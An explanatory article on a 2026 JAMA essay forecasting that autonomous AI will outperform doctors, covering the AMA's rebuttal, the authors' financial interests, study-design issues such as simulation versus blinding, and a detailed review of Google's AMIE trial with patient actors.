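# The JAMA essay on AI outperforming doctors, and the American Medical Association's rejection of it

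## What the JAMA essay argues and who wrote it

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an opinion essay whose four authors argued that artificial intelligence (AI) working alone will soon give better care than doctors, with or without AI, on the thinking tasks of medicine. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), rejected the essay. He objected that some of the studies behind it are simulations rather than blinded experiments and that others contradict it, according to a Wired report summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

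JAMA began in 1883 as the Journal of the American Medical Association and is among the most widely read journals in medicine. It is owned and published by the AMA, which *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) calls the biggest physicians' group in the United States. The journal's editors choose what to print without asking the association, and an article in JAMA does not state AMA policy, so it is not odd that the AMA's chief executive attacked an essay published there. In 1999 the AMA dismissed JAMA's editor, George Lundberg, over the timing of a paper on what American students counted as sex, which came out during President Clinton's impeachment trial. After the outcry, the AMA set up an oversight committee to shield later editors from its management.

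Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla wrote the essay, titled "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" Autonomous AI makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Most reports give the publication date as August 17, 2026, including Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and the journal digest epocrates, in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The trade magazines Medical Economics, in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), and Physicians Practice, in *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), give August 14.

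JAMA ran the piece as a Perspective, a format for opinion. But according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a polemic against the journal in The Medical Republic, JAMA's own press release called it a "peer-reviewed study" and Forbes wrote of "new research". Even if it was peer-reviewed, the essay is not a study, because the authors ran no experiment. They argued from other people's comparisons of doctors and AI, so the essay is about as strong as those comparisons and the authors' reading of them.

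### Terms for reading the studies

Most of the systems in these comparisons are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and hold conversations. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022.

Suppose researchers want to know whether an LLM can recognise a blood clot in the lung. The simplest test is a vignette, a written summary of a patient's case. It might describe a 45-year-old woman who has been short of breath since yesterday, flew home from Sydney three days ago and has one swollen calf. The writer has already decided that the flight and the calf matter. A patient actor, trained to play a patient from a script, makes the test harder. The actor complains of breathlessness and mentions the flight only if asked about travel, so the researchers learn something about the LLM's questioning as well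 as its reasoning. Both tests are simulations, because no real patient's care depends on the result.

The essay's authors cite a small randomised trial from 2023, which Medical Economics summarises. Chance decided whether each of the 32 patients, all with type 2 diabetes, adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI or had a doctor adjust it in the usual way, so the groups otherwise differed only by luck. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days in the AI group and more than 56 days in the other group.

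Blinding keeps patients, clinicians or assessors from knowing which treatment or tool was used. Drug trials do this with a dummy pill that looks like the real one. In studies of AI, the worry is usually that a doctor grading two treatment plans might mark one up or down because they know a machine wrote it. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, from Sensible Medicine, lists the lack of blinding among the limits of a study of AI in virtual urgent care, where experienced doctors judged right from wrong. Blinding is separate from realism, since researchers can blind a simulation or run an unblinded trial on real patients.

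Studies also differ in whether they measure process or outcomes. A process measure records whether care was done properly, such as whether the doctor ordered the right scan, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM that advised clinicians improved how they documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Ranji writes that hospitals learned over decades of quality-improvement work that some process measures follow outcomes closely and others hardly at all. Many of the studies the essay relies on measure process.

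### The argument, premise by premise

The authors start with what AI can do now, and limit themselves to five cognitive medical tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. They write that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors on all five. The chronic disease claim is narrower than it sounds, since Medical Economics lists only four conditions under it: high blood lipids, osteoarthritis, diabetes and breast cancer. For the other tasks, the authors rely on studies such as Google's test of its AMIE system with patient actors, tests of OpenAI's models on written hospital cases, and Microsoft's evaluation of a system that had to order tests within a budget.

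Some critics accept much of this. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, answered the essay at length and then published a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. They quote him in that reply, which appears in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, as agreeing that AI will often do better than doctors at diagnosing and managing a case when it starts from "a curated set of facts". His reservation is that somebody must first get those facts from a patient who may be frightened or forgetful and usually does not know which ones matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that AI already does this better than doctors. Their argument depends heavily on AI's ability to do this task, because an autonomous system would have to gather the facts itself.

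The authors next claim that the gap between AI and doctors will widen. They point out that most of the published studies predate reasoning models, LLMs that work through a problem in steps before they answer, which appeared in late 2024. Many researchers also tested the models as released, without instructions suited to the clinical task, and the authors think this makes the models look worse than they are. They expect doctors to suffer from deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to do the task, which researchers have reported among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. According to IT之家, Emanuel told Wired that the forecast is for four years ahead and asked whether anyone doubts that AI will be well ahead of doctors by then. As far as the models are concerned, this is the best supported of the premises. Deskilling supports it less strongly, but the authors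 hardly need it, because the gap will widen if the models improve and doctors stay as skilled as they are now.

The authors next discuss hybrid care, in which a doctor and an AI both contribute to the decision, and they disagree with almost every medical body about it. The AMA prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence" to emphasize that it assists doctors rather than replacing them, and the American College of Physicians, which represents internists, also wants AI to complement the doctor's judgement. Both assume that care is safer with a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve what the AI proposes before it takes effect. The authors argue that this is true only while the human is better than the AI. Once AI alone is "consistently superior" to humans alone, they argue, adding the human lowers performance. They cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments on people working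 with AI, and they attribute the lower performance partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when told it is more accurate.

Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time and doctors correct it, they can also introduce errors. Over 100,000 decisions, an AI with that accuracy would make 100 errors. A reviewing doctor who caught half of them would remove 50. But if the doctor also wrongly overturned one in every thousand of the AI's right answers, that would add about 100 new errors, leaving patients worse off, with about 150 errors instead of 100. If the AI were right only 80 per cent of the time, the same doctor would remove 10,000 errors and add 80.

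In general, let e be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor catches, and w the share of right answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. Review helps when

c × e > w × (1 − e)

and harms when the inequality runs the other way. As e shrinks, the doctor has less to catch and more to spoil. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a doctor who catches half the errors must overturn fewer than about one right answer in 2,000 to be of any use.

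The formula does not include the doctor's unaided accuracy, so an AI can outperform doctors and still do worse than a doctor and AI together. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 80 per cent, but the doctor catches half of the AI's mistakes and spoils only 2 per cent of its right answers, the pair is right about 93 per cent of the time. The essay's conclusion therefore also depends on how doctors behave when they review an AI's work, which only experiments can show. It also requires AI to be consistently superior at the task in question, which is a stronger claim than the essay's statement that AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at the five tasks today.

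Medical Economics compares this to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. For some years, teams of humans and programs were the strongest players, but by 2017 programs alone had overtaken even the best of these teams. The comparison supports the idea that hybrids can be the strongest for a time and then be overtaken. It is less useful for predicting timing, because doctors and LLMs lack the complete information about a patient that a chess program has about the board.

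The authors conclude from these premises that AI alone will give the best care in the five tasks, a prospect they call "unsettling" but probable. They forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated this forecast in the health news outlet STAT on September 9, according to the notice for Emanuel (2026), *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

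The essay forecasts when AI will be ready, not when it will be widely adopted. Before that happens, Emanuel told Southwick, somebody has to settle who approves these systems, who is liable for their mistakes and who pays for them, and "at the moment, none of them are set up". The essay is partly an attempt to get that work started. Baker-Butler said one aim was to get health system leaders to stop ignoring the issue. The forecast's wording is also imprecise. Software that beats doctors in one narrow service would satisfy "some", while "many" would mean a different profession, and the two would require very different preparations.

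### What the authors reviewed, left out and conceded

Emanuel became interested in the subject when Wachter sent him the manuscript of a book on AI in medicine, about ten months before Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote their reply to Wachter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler say they then reviewed all articles comparing physicians with AI published since January 2024. IT之家 reports that there were hundreds of studies. They chose the starting date to capture the best and most recent models, but they also included the insulin trial, which dates from 2023.

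A meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 83 earlier studies, found no clear advantage for AI. According to epocrates, the authors dismissed it because 80 of the 83 studies had tested older versions of ChatGPT, and they set aside another unfavourable study because it left out the strongest models. Epocrates points out that the models in the favourable studies, including GPT-4 and o3, also have successors.

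The unequal treatment is partly defensible. If an old model beat doctors, a better successor presumably will too, whereas an old model's failure does not show what its successor can do. But this reasoning supports only claims about the future, not the claim that AI already matches or beats doctors. Where the two sets of studies tested models of the same generation, a study that found no advantage for AI counts against those that did, and the authors cannot discount it just because the model is old.

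The argument does not cover surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy or interventional radiology (procedures that a doctor guides by live imaging), because they all need hands and current robots cannot do them on their own. The authors also make an exception of radiology, where they think doctor and AI together still work best because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists, which is consistent with their rule about hybrids. Emanuel added in his interview with Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can manage without AI when a power cut or a cyberattack shuts down the computers. That need is in some tension with a forecast of deskilling.

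Medical Economics reports several caveats that the authors themselves state. The largest is that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Emanuel acknowledges that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics. He attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment, without which hospitals can hardly test AI working alone. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is still missing. The cardiologist Eric Topol commented on X that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven" for this reason.

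A reader put the difficulty more sharply in a comment on the oncologist Vinay Prasad's post about the essay. The reader wrote that in studies where a model beats doctors, a human expert has assembled and checked the case before the model sees it, and nobody counts that person's work. The criticism is fair for the studies that used vignettes but less so for those with patient actors, where the system had to ask its own questions, although a script still fixed the answers.

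The authors also acknowledge a few studies since 2024 in which doctors alone matched or beat AI, including studies of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and of cases with atypical features. If AI does worse on atypical cases in general, an average score won't show it, and a doctor's review might be worth keeping for those patients even where AI does better on average.

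Their remaining caveat is that LLMs still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, in which researchers feed a model material designed to make it fail. The comment under Prasad's post cites a 2025 experiment in Communications Medicine, in which researchers planted a single false detail in clinical text and the models repeated or elaborated on it in 50 to 82 per cent of their outputs. Real records contain accidental errors, such as a mistaken diagnosis copied from one note to the next for years, so this weakness could also matter in routine care.

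### The authors and their interests

Ezekiel Emanuel is an oncologist, bioethicist and vice provost for global initiatives at the University of Pennsylvania. He was the founding chair of the bioethics department at the National Institutes of Health and advises the head of the World Health Organization, according to *Ezekiel J. Emanuel, MD, PhD*, his profile at Penn LDI, the university's institute of health economics. He also advised the White House on health policy. The Medical Republic reports that he is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with holdings in health care. Much of the coverage leaves out this role; epocrates, for example, counts only two of the four authors as having commercial positions.

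Those two are Neal Khosla and his father, Vinod. Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online. He wrote on X that Curai's founding mission was "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine", which is very nearly the essay's thesis. Vinod is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai. When the essay came out, he posted "Game mostly over for human doctors vs. AI?"

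Abe Baker-Butler graduated from Yale in 2025 and works as a research assistant to Emanuel, according to his University of Pennsylvania staff page. The Medical Republic attacks his lack of medical or technical training but does not attribute any financial interest to him.

JAMA did not hide these interests. The Medical Republic complains that the journal printed the authors' biographies but did not tell readers how those interests might bear on the argument. The publishing critic Kent Anderson called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing". In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics*, Sharma, a primary care physician, suggests that a direct financial incentive to promote autonomous health AI may be "the strongest possible conflict of interest". The Medical Republic also stresses that JAMA rejects 95 per cent of the research it receives, but that figure is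 irrelevant to an opinion piece.

The disclosure could easily have been more prominent. In the second paragraph of a separate article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla says that he has invested in a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded, and that doctors there supervise AI assistants. If that company is Curai, as it appears to be, it currently sells hybrid care, which the essay's authors expect to fall behind. The financial interest is still real, because a clinic that no longer had to pay a doctor to review each case would have much lower costs.

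Prasad, who has often criticised conflicts of interest in medicine, was unimpressed by the outrage. He wrote that the "vast majority" of essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that this essay's disclosures included trivial items, such as a speaking fee from a university, that obscure the important ones. He would welcome a rebuttal by an author without conflicts beside every conflicted article, provided JAMA did the same for drugs and devices. The only figure in the debate is lower than he suggests. An audit cited by The Medical Republic found a conflict tied to the product under discussion in nearly 22 per cent of JAMA's 2016 editorials on drugs and devices by doctors based in the United States. The audit counted only that direct kind of tie, so its figure is not directly comparable with Prasad's claim.

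None of this makes a premise of the essay false. The scores from Google's doctors and patient actors are the same whoever cites them, and readers can look them up. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents doctors, whose work the authors propose to hand over. The authors' stake matters more where readers have to trust their judgement, which in this essay is on which studies to set aside, whether results from simulated patients apply to real ones, and the date of 2030.

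## Why the AMA's chief executive rejected the essay

John Whyte first responded to the essay with arguments about the nature of medicine, and addressed the evidence later. On August 19 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework on the doctor's role in the age of AI, and Whyte discussed it and the essay with Axios. Owens quotes him as saying "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop". He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want to go to an emergency room and "be treated by an LLM". He also doubted that simply performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he called an art.

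These remarks mostly don't address the essay's proposal, which is to have AI choose the tests and leave work that needs hands to people. A patient with chest pain would still need someone to attach the leads for a heart tracing, draw blood and perhaps open a blocked artery.

On LinkedIn, Whyte wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but that medicine "is not a collection of tasks", according to The Medical Republic. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* summarises his point as saying that accurate diagnosis and treatment matter, but so do human judgement and intuition. Whyte concedes a good deal here, because the essay's claim is only about tasks, and a reader could accept its forecast for all five tasks and still agree with him.

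The disagreement would then be over how much of medicine is left once AI does the tasks, and whether that part needs a doctor. Prasad suspects less is left than doctors think. He guesses that an oncologist spends perhaps 5 per cent of the week in long conversations about end-of-life care, and thinks an oncology nurse or a palliative care doctor could often hold them. Southwick reports that the AMA's framework assigns more to doctors, including "balancing competing risks" and fitting decisions to each patient's preferences. But weighing risks is also thinking work, and researchers could compare how well doctors and AI do it.

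Whyte told Wired that some of the studies cited in the essay are simulations, not blinded experiments, and that some contradict the essay's conclusion. He added that AI tools have to be used within "a care plan that's governed by a physician". Landymore (2026) relayed these comments on September 4 in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*.

Some studies do contradict the essay, as Whyte said, but that does little to show the essay is wrong. Any review of hundreds of studies will include some with contrary findings, and the authors acknowledge several. The quality of those studies matters more, as does whether the authors had sound reasons for discounting them. Whyte's example was a February study in which members of the public struggled to get the medical help they needed from chatbots. A reader commenting on Prasad's post points out that the essay cites this study.

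### Simulation and blinding

Whyte's objection to the simulations, at least as Landymore paraphrases it, conflates blinding with realism. Blinding guards against the effects of people's expectations, both patients' and those of the doctors who grade the answers. A patient who distrusts machines might report more pain, or stop taking the tablets, because a machine prescribed them.

Testing on real patients helps show whether a result from actors or written cases also holds in a clinic, and blinding a study does not test this. An actor follows a script, portrays one illness chosen in advance, and is not harmed by bad advice from the AI. Real patients can forget when the pain began, have several illnesses at once, or be unable to afford the drug.

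Whether a study is a simulation is separate from whether its graders knew which answers came from a machine. Google's test of AMIE was a simulation with patient actors, and it was blinded. The urgent care study that Sensible Medicine criticises had real patients but no blinding.

Landymore calls blinded experiments the gold standard of medical studies. Blinding works better for drugs than for doctors, because researchers can give some patients a dummy pill, but a patient who meets a doctor in person knows that the doctor is human. Researchers can hide the difference if everyone communicates by typed messages, as long as the machine's speed and prose style do not reveal it. But then they are no longer testing ordinary care, because the doctor cannot see how ill the patient looks. Patients in a real trial would also have to agree beforehand that a machine might treat them. Trials comparing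 surgery with physiotherapy are also hard to blind, but researchers still learn from them.

Blinding the people who assess the results is much easier. According to *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026), when Harvard researchers compared an OpenAI model with two doctors on emergency room cases, the two graders, also doctors, did not know which diagnoses were the machine's. Researchers can do the same with outcomes by asking a panel to decide from the records whether each patient's treatment failed, without telling the panel whether a doctor or an AI chose it. Blinding also matters less for outcomes that leave little room for opinion, such as the number of deaths, than for scores such as "quality of reasoning", which a grader's feelings about AI can affect.

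A lack of blinding does not necessarily favor the AI. The graders in these studies are usually doctors, and if algorithm aversion is as common among experts as the essay claims, an unblinded doctor might give the AI a lower grade. Whyte would need to show which way the bias ran in a given study before it could count against the essay.

### From a right answer to a healthier patient

Whyte's objection is much stronger without the point about blinding, leaving only the one about simulation. An AI can do well on simulated tasks without making any real patient healthier, because recovery also depends on several steps that come after a right answer.

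Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients correctly and a doctor only 70. If half of the 20 extra correct diagnoses change the treatment, 10 patients are treated differently. If eight of them follow the new treatment and it works for half of those, four patients in 100 are better off. These figures are invented, but a 20-point gap in a test could easily shrink in this way. It could even reverse if the AI also ordered more unnecessary scans and biopsies, some of which injure people.

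Ranji makes this criticism more carefully than Whyte does. He starts from the health researcher Avedis Donabedian's division of the quality of care into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes and outcomes. Ranji says hospitals adopted some process measures on weak evidence, and their quality scores often missed trust, communication and unintended harms. He thinks researchers are repeating the mistake with AI by scoring it on history-taking, choice of tests and adherence to guidelines, and inferring that it gives better care. He wants comparisons in real clinics that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience.

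His example is the Kenyan trial, which the research centre NIHR Birmingham BRC describes as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work in 16 clinics with or without an LLM that read their notes and flagged possible mistakes. Patients never saw the tool. According to epocrates, blinded reviewers found that officers who had it wrote more complete notes and chose more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatments. But *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other.

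Ranji reads this as no improvement in the outcome, but the trial supports a slightly weaker conclusion. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. That range includes both no effect and a benefit large enough that most health ministries would pay for it. So few patients in either group had failures that even a trial of 9,691 patients was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers write that any benefit is "probably modest".

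The trial also tested a form of hybrid care. The model, GPT-4o, checked the officers' notes in the background, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, and the officers were free to ignore its advice. Emanuel could reply that they probably ignored some good advice, as he would expect in hybrid care. So the trial is good evidence for Ranji's general point that process and outcome can diverge, but it does not show how patients would fare with AI alone.

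### What a forecast needs

The essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and Emanuel replies to critics that the forecast is for four years from now. This answers part of the objection, because nobody can run a trial in 2026 of a model that won't exist until 2030.

The forecast needs reasons to expect both that models will improve and that their improvement will carry over from tests to clinics. The first is easy to support, but the second is harder, and the passage of four years is not itself a reason to expect it. Later models will probably make fewer of the clinical errors that come from bad reasoning. Better reasoning may help only a little when a patient leaves out a symptom or never collects the prescription, although a better model might also ask better questions. epocrates notes that the exchange of information between model and user is a known point of failure,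 and many vignette studies skip that exchange.

The most useful evidence would come from testing successive models both on simulated cases and in clinics. If clinical results improved each time simulated-case scores did, even by less, the authors could reasonably project the trend forward. If clinical results stayed flat while those scores rose, Whyte's objection would apply to the 2030 models too.

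Some real-world studies could begin without new rules on liability and payment, whose absence Emanuel blames for the lack of such research. Researchers can record an AI's diagnoses of real patients without showing them to anyone, let doctors treat the patients as usual, and later compare both sets of diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have. Such a study would measure accuracy on real cases without putting anyone at risk. It could not measure the AI's effect on health outcomes, because nobody would act on its advice. It would also help to measure how often doctors misdiagnose their patients. Emanuel says the rate is high, but he told Southwick that nobody knows it precisely.

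How much evidence is enough depends on what people intend to do with it. According to a journal editorial quoted by Futurism, there is "no clear agreement" on how much evidence a claim of clinical impact requires. A clinic that wants to remove its doctors from a service should first have outcome data from real patients. Emanuel mostly asks regulators, insurers and medical schools to start preparing, and a fair chance that he is right is enough to justify that. If he is talking about planning and Whyte is talking about replacing doctors now, they disagree less than the headlines suggest. But the essay also claims that AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors, and pointing to 2030 does not support that claim.

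Prasad thinks the whole argument is of little use. He finds the essay's central claim entirely possible and is surprised that anyone would disagree. He also accepts that doctors who override an AI might make care worse. But he sees no point in fighting over the future when doctors could be debating what to do in clinic tomorrow, such as whether to extend a patient's blood thinners. He thinks as little of publishing such predictions in JAMA as he does of "reading and getting mad about it".

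The chief executive is right that neither side can settle by argument what AI will do in 2030. But medical schools have to decide now what to teach, and for that decision a rough forecast is better than none. A student who entered an American medical school in 2026 will normally graduate in 2030 and finish specialist training in 2033 at the earliest.

### Who should govern the care plan

Whyte's demand that a physician govern the care plan concerns who should decide, and it does not depend on his complaints about the studies. Even if every study in the essay had followed real patients and none had contradicted its argument, he could still hold that someone must answer for the plan and that this should be a doctor. If AI turned out to be useless outside simulations, that would not show why a doctor should govern the plan rather than, say, a nurse practitioner or the patient.

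Whyte defends the demand on practical grounds as well as on principle. *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer there in November that hospitals judge AI too much by cost and should ask whether their patients got better outcomes. He does not oppose the technology, and thinks that doctors who use AI may replace those who don't. But he insisted that AI must support doctors' decisions, and said that a chatbot managing everybody's health would be bad for physicians and patients.

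If outcomes are the test, the doctor's role has to be judged by them too. If a good trial found that patients did better with AI alone, Whyte would have to give up the requirement for a doctor or defend it on other grounds, such as accountability. In June the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. But according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, its October framework on AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. That leaves open the possibility that such authority won't always be reserved for doctors.

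The AMA has the most self-interest in this demand, because the income and standing of the doctors it represents depend on who governs care. Its members appear to want Whyte to take this position. In March the AMA (2026) received a resolution proposing that it draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. EMARKETER reports that in a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99 per cent of physicians said that doctors should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey did not include their patients.

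## Google's AMIE in consultations with patient actors

In their reply to Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler claimed that AI gathers information from patients better than doctors do. They based this largely on a trial of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an LLM that Google built to interview patients by text and diagnose them. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in consultations with patient actors. The specialists who graded the consultations preferred AMIE's by a wide margin. But another experiment in the paper suggests that AMIE got no more useful information from the actors than the doctors did, and was instead better at interpreting it.

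### How Google trained AMIE

Google built AMIE by further training PaLM 2, a general-purpose LLM, on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts of about 89,000 real consultations in the United States. Because the transcripts left out many diseases and were full of slang, sarcasm and interruptions, the researchers also had AMIE generate practice consultations.

For each disease, AMIE wrote a patient's case from web search results and then played every part in the consultation. One copy was the patient, another was the doctor, and a moderator decided when the conversation was over. A critic, which had the correct diagnosis, then told the doctor how to improve, and the doctor started again with the same patient. In an example from the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the patient has carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at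 the wrist. The critic advised the doctor to ask which fingers were weak and whether moving the neck made the symptoms worse, and the doctor asked both questions on the next attempt. But the critic missed a more important fault, because the doctor should also have sent the patient to have the hand examined.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. The researchers discarded conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis, trained AMIE on the rest, and used the new version to generate the next batch. Peter Szolovits, a referee of the paper, wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that he had expected a system that helped train itself to "go off the rails". Discarding the conversations with wrong diagnoses probably helped prevent this, since AMIE did not have to judge which diagnosis was right.

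In a live consultation, AMIE prepares each reply in three steps. It summarises what the patient has said and lists possible diagnoses and missing facts, then drafts a reply, then checks the draft for errors and tone.

### From first message to rating

Medical schools often test students with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). The student moves between stations, usually 8 to 12, and sees a patient actor at each one while an examiner marks a checklist. Google's researchers adapted this format to text chat. They used 159 scenarios (75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from Britain), mostly covering heart, lung, gut and nerve diseases. They left out pediatric and psychiatric cases.

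Ten of the doctors worked in India and ten in Canada, and their median experience after specialist training was seven years. An actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and for at most 20 minutes each time. The researchers didn't tell the actors which was which, and they instructed both AMIE and the doctors not to reveal whether they were human.

In one scenario, the actor played Patricia Wilson, a 45-year-old smoker who had felt chest pain two hours earlier while walking home from lunch. When the doctor asked about her age and medical conditions, she gave her age and mentioned a vitamin supplement. AMIE asked almost the same question but gave examples, including past surgery, and she told it about her gallstones, an operation on her veins and an old pneumonia. Only the doctor asked what made the pain better or worse, and learned that walking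 worsened it and rest relieved it, which is typical of heart pain. Both ranked a heart problem as the most likely cause. AMIE told her to be examined in person immediately, with an electrocardiogram and blood tests, whereas the doctor told her to go to an emergency room if the pain came back. AMIE's advice was safer in this case, but across all 159 cases the specialists found no significant difference in how appropriately AMIE and the doctors referred patients for further care.

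After each conversation, the doctor or AMIE filled in a form listing three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and recommending tests, treatment and follow-up. The actor rated the conversation. Three specialists from a pool of 33, who knew the correct diagnosis, then graded the transcript and the form. The same three graded both consultations for a scenario, in random order and without being told which was AMIE's.

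### The results

AMIE named the correct diagnosis first significantly more often than the doctors did. If they were equally accurate, a gap that large would appear in only about two of every thousand such trials. AMIE also led when the specialists counted the first three or first ten diagnoses. Its lead on long lists is less impressive because it usually gave ten diagnoses while the doctors averaged five, but list length cannot explain its lead on the first choice. The specialists accepted closely related diagnoses as correct, but AMIE still led when the researchers required an exact match. AMIE matched or beat the doctors in every group of scenarios except the one covering urology, obstetrics and gynaecology.

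The specialists also scored the consultations on 32 criteria and preferred AMIE on 30. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including those on empathy. Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote the specialists' scores for five parts of the history. The last column gives the supplement's figures for how much the three specialists agreed on whether AMIE had done at least as well as the doctor. A score of 1 is complete agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

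| Part of the history | AMIE rated favourably | Doctors rated favourably | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | 97% | 50% | 0.87 |
| Systems review (symptoms elsewhere in the body) | 88% | 35% | 0.88 |
| Past medical history | 85% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Family history | 50% | 21% | 0.80 |
| Medication history | 68% | 45% | 0.51 |

These gaps are too large to be luck, and they held up when Google strengthened the trial. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, a preprint by Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), had reported AMIE ahead on 28 of the 32 criteria across 149 scenarios, with only one specialist grading each. A referee objected to the single grader, so the researchers recruited two more for every case.

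### Better questions or better reasoning

The percentages in the table are grades for how well AMIE and the doctors took the history, not measures of how much useful information each obtained. To test that, the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the doctors themselves. The actors also wrote about as many words to the doctors as to AMIE. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE was "approximately equivalent" to the doctors at acquiring information and better at interpreting it. Szolovits interpreted the result the same way.

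An LLM graded the diagnoses in this experiment, and its grades for individual answers agreed only moderately with the specialists' grades. But its overall results in the main comparison were close to theirs, so the finding is probably sound.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler have some support for saying that AMIE's histories were more thorough, but not for saying that this made its diagnoses better. A doctor can take a worse history by an examiner's standards and still learn enough to make the diagnosis. One who already suspects a heart attack, for example, may skip the family history, lose marks for it, and still be right. Patricia Wilson's gallstones did not change the first diagnosis on either list. A fuller history could still matter for treatment, because a doctor who hasn't asked about a patient's medicines may prescribe one that reacts badly with them, and a test of diagnosis would not reveal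 this.

The essay's argument can still hold after this correction, because an autonomous system that asks questions as well as a doctor and reasons better from the answers would still give better diagnoses. Wachter questioned whether AI could get the facts at all without a doctor to collect them, and AMIE was able to get them, at least from actors.

### Objections that could change the ranking

Doctors rarely diagnose new patients by text chat. The 20 doctors had two practice sessions, whereas Google had trained AMIE on thousands of consultations in this format. AMIE also wrote longer replies, which may have made it seem more caring. The specialists approved of how the doctors elicited the main complaint only half the time, which is suspiciously low for people who take histories for a living. In a normal consultation, the doctors might well match or overtake AMIE on history-taking and empathy.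 The format is less likely to explain the whole gap in diagnosis, because AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors even when it used the transcripts of their consultations. To close that gap, speaking to the patients would have to improve the doctors' reasoning as well as their questions.

The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who knew their scripts and could describe symptoms clearly. That made the task easier for both AMIE and the doctors, so for most patients it probably affects the size of the gap but not which does better. The ranking would change only if AMIE coped worse than doctors with patients who are hard to understand. To look into this, the researchers had an LLM play patients with different personalities. AMIE was about as accurate with chatty patients and worriers as with ordinary ones, and somewhat less accurate with angry ones. Its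 accuracy fell much further when the patient spoke poor English. A referee made publishing that result a condition of accepting the paper. No doctors interviewed these simulated patients, so nobody knows whether doctors would have done better, though a doctor in the room can ask such a patient to point to where it hurts.

Nobody could examine the patients either. The researchers had advised the OSCE laboratories to favour conditions that a doctor could reasonably assess by text, so the lack of an examination probably did little to hurt the doctors' performance in most scenarios. But the list of conditions includes acute appendicitis, where a doctor would normally press on the abdomen. For conditions like that, an examination could put doctors ahead of an AI that only chats. If a nurse examined the patient and typed in the findings, AMIE's advantage in reasoning might return.

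The anonymous referee thought the study's greatest weakness was that nearly all the patients were ill. The referee wrote that well over 80 per cent of the work on new symptoms in primary care is ruling out disease. An AI that lists ten possible diagnoses for every headache could send many healthy people for scans. Google added ten scenarios without a new disease, such as constipation that had already cleared up. AMIE again appeared to do better, but ten cases are too few to be sure. With a realistic mix of patients, doctors could do better than AMIE at choosing which tests to order, even if AMIE remained better at identifying disease when it was present.

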